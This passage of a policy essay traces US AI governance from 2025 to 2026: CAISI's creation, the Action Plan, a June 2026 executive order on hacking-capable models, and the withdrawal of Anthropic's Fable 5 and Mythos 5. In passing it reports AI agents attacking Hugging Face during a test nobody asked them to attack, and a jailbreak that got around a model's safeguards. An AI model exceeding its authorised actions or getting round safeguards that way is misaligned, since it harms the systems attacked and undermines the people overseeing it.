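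In June 2026 Trump went a little further in a national security memorandum. It requires AI systems that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. "Steerable" and "controllable" are about whether a system does what its operators tell it, so under another name, part of the worry about loss of control had become military policy.

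### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

The institute began to change before it was renamed. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, and news outlets warned that month that planned job cuts at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would affect its recently hired staff. It is unclear how many people the institute lost. In March, Wired reported that NIST had removed mentions of AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from its agreement with outside scientists who worked with the institute, and had asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias.

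Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025 in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He complained that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

The institute was an odd target for this complaint because it had no regulatory power. It wrote voluntary guidelines and tested models that companies chose to share. Lutnick did not name any model it had censored or any innovator it had held back. His remark makes more sense as a criticism of Biden's AI policy as a whole, although Trump had revoked Biden's order more than four months earlier.

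The department gave CAISI six tasks, several of which continued the institute's work. CAISI would write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, sign voluntary agreements with developers, test models for national security risks, and develop testing methods with other agencies. It would also compare American AI systems with adversaries' systems and look for flaws or foreign influence in the adversaries' systems.

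The sixth task was to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In November 2024 the institute had hosted the first meeting of an international network of government bodies that study AI safety. CAISI was now supposed to represent the industry's interests abroad while judging whether its products were dangerous. Many agencies both promote and inspect an industry, but the combination has a poor history. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

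Apart from the word "safety" in its name, CAISI mainly lost scope. The department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A tester can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws by giving it software to examine, but it is much harder to demonstrate today that a more capable system will escape control in three years. The phrase "demonstrable risks" therefore tended to exclude loss of control, without denying that it could happen. Later events could still meet that standard, and part of the risk of losing control became demonstrable when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

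### How other groups reacted

Several organizations that worry about dangerous AI were pleased with the Action Plan. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, was "particularly excited" about the section on testing frontier models, but said the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. Americans for Responsible Innovation described the investment in interpretability, control and robustness as the heart of the plan. It disliked the proposals to withhold money from states with "onerous" AI rules and to buy only "objective" models, which it expected to divide the parties. One researcher at IAPS, a think tank on AI policy and security, looked forward to the new arrangements for responding to AI incidents, and another praised the attention to secure and reliable military systems.

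Opponents of heavy regulation supported some of the same parts of the plan. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* agreed that the government should stay at the forefront of evaluating frontier models, although the institute had applauded Vance in Paris for rejecting precautionary rules. Agreement was easy because the testing imposed no obligations on companies. Groups could see it as a first step toward stricter rules or a substitute for them, depending on whether they wanted such rules.

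In July 2025, dozens of labor, consumer and civil rights groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" and accused the administration of letting technology companies write the rules, though their main concerns were jobs, privacy and corporate power. In November, the defense think tank CNAS (2025) wrote that an innovation-first approach "does not negate the need for risk assessment and preparedness". It said that loss of control, along with cyberattacks and biological risks, demanded serious attention from policymakers.

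The institute's new name also divided opinion. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie treated the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission and saw the institute's survival as a sign of bipartisan support. A month later, Carvao (2025) thought the change marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

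### New words or less power

In MacKenzie's interpretation, the administration rejected the vocabulary of AI safety but kept the substance. The law firm Steptoe found support for this in the Action Plan, noting "seeming nods to AI safety" in the sections on interpretability, control, testing and weapons. Nearly every project in those sections would have been familiar to an AI safety researcher in 2024. The plan's instructions for NIST also fit this interpretation, because the White House told the agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its existing guide to managing AI risks, and none of those subjects has much to do with pathogens or loss of control.

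The more critical interpretation is that the administration kept voluntary testing and gave up any power to act on the results. If CAISI found that a model could guide a novice through making a virus and told the company, nothing in the Action Plan would let the testers stop the company from releasing it. If the model were open, the government also could not recall it after release. The White House had written that the decision to release an open model was "fundamentally up to the developer".

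This criticism is right about the weakness but partly wrong about its history, because Biden's officials couldn't have stopped the release either. The institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let it see major new models before release, but the Congressional Research Service noted that they did not cover every frontier company or require anyone to tell the public what the tests found. In 2025 Trump ended a requirement, still in force in 2024, that companies share alarming test results with the government.

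The difference is smaller for a company like Anthropic, which published such results itself, than for one that wanted to hide them. Voluntary testing works worst on companies that want to hide their results, and those are the most important ones to test.

### Which recommendations the government carried out

CAISI carried out some of the plan. In September 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found easier to hijack than American ones and more likely to repeat Chinese government propaganda. Anthropic and OpenAI continued to share models with it before release, and in the spring of 2026 many of the other leading companies agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

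In May 2025, Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the existing DNA screening rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed in August without a new version. DNA screening addresses the only catastrophic risk for which the Action Plan had proposed mandatory measures.

The plan's call to recruit experts is harder to assess. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, told Politico in June 2026 that because officials had dismissed the risks, they had done "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", as PYMNTS reported. CAISI's testing program shows that this is an exaggeration, and Khan had served a Democratic administration. But he was describing a specific failure, in which officials had to decide that month whether the public could use a new model and had no settled process for deciding.

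### The June 2026 order

Anthropic forced the decision in April 2026 by announcing that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding ways to break into software. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He first praised his own refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", then wrote that advanced AI introduced "new national security considerations".

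Under the order, the government develops classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

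The delay is useful because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. If a model can find a hole in the software that runs a water plant, the plant's engineers need to find and close it before a criminal gets the model. A month's head start won't protect everyone, but it could give defenders time to repair some of the worst flaws.

This design is better than Biden's computing threshold in one respect, because Trump's officials would test the dangerous ability directly. However, Biden's threshold was public, so a company could calculate whether it applied, while the new one is secret. The order is also narrower, because it applies only to hacking. It would not cover a model that could design a biological virus but was mediocre at breaking into computers, although the Action Plan had discussed the two dangers together.

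Trump wrote that nothing in that part of the order authorized mandatory licensing or "preclearance", meaning government approval before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that he could not lawfully have imposed such a system without a supporting statute, and the order did not invoke one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026), published in the same journal, praised the order for creating the framework of a workable system but criticized it for leaving participation optional. The Congressional Research Service also warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part.

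The order also doesn't address systems that act without instructions. Trump told the attorney general to prosecute "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer, including people who employ AI agents. The following month, AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test set by a company that had not asked for the attack, so a prosecutor might not have found anyone who had used the agents to break in.

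### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The voluntary approach lasted ten days before the government issued a compulsory order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that Lutnick signed the letter.

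The department was probably relying on export control law, which Congress designed to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign rivals. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The department can also send a single company a letter requiring it to get a license, without the usual public notice, as it had done to block sales of advanced chips to China.

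It is doubtful whether this law covers the use of a chatbot. A customer who types a question into a website receives only an answer, and the model stays on the company's computers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software this way, and Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to such use. Mayer Brown (2026) called the department's claim to control access to a model "novel". In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department had also dropped a more obvious tool, a Biden rule that would have put the weights of some models on the export control list, as a Harvard Law Review essay points out.

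Sacks, who had left the czar job by then, defended the decision. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. He said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He complained that the company, which he had accused of fear-mongering eight months earlier, had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

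Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Rozenshtein thought the facts were unclear. He also reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon was right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February, so officials may have been retaliating, which makes the episode poor evidence of how dangerous Fable 5 was. But they probably would not have chosen this justification if they thought the government should have no role in keeping a dangerous model off the market.

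About two weeks later, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" for customers. OpenAI got permission for a wider release on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because every company has now seen what may happen if it refuses a request. The center is a Democratic-leaning think tank and has many reasons to criticize Trump, but OpenAI's behavior fits its argument. The government finished the framework in August and was still keeping it secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.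 A month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not say which models it covered.

| | Biden's order, until January 2025 | Action Plan and CAISI, 2025 | From June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety test results | Required for the largest models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government tests before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary on paper |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None in the June order, but officials used export controls |
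| How officials choose models | Published computing threshold | Agreement with companies | Classified hacking tests |

### Whether the risks called for government control

In January 2025, the White House described Biden's AI policy as "onerous and unnecessary government control". Seventeen months later, the government took two of the country's most capable models off the market because they might help people hack, a danger Biden's order had named.

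Officials could defend both decisions. No model in January 2025 could hack as well as Mythos, and Lutnick had told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks. On this view, the government should leave companies alone until a danger is real and then act quickly, which avoids years of paperwork over dangers that never materialize. The position is coherent, and the reporting duty might not have worked better, since Anthropic announced what Mythos could do without being required to.

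A government that waits for the danger to come still needs a lawful way to act when it does. It needs staff who can judge whether a jailbreak is serious, a published standard for what counts as too dangerous, and some way for a company to appeal. Officials who expected to need these could have asked Congress for them in 2025. Instead they improvised with an export law, and the result was harder on business than the policy they had revoked. Biden's reporting rule would have required some weeks of paperwork a year from each large developer. The June letter stopped Anthropic from selling its two best models for nearly three weeks, with little warning and under criteria that, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out, the public has never seen.

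By then the principle was less controversial. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside testers found unacceptably risky, provided there were protections against political favoritism. Even the Center for American Progress, one of the administration's sharpest critics, conceded that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and asked Congress to write a law with disclosure and judicial review. Sacks, Amodei and the Center now all accepted that some models could be too dangerous to sell, at least when the danger was cyberattacks.
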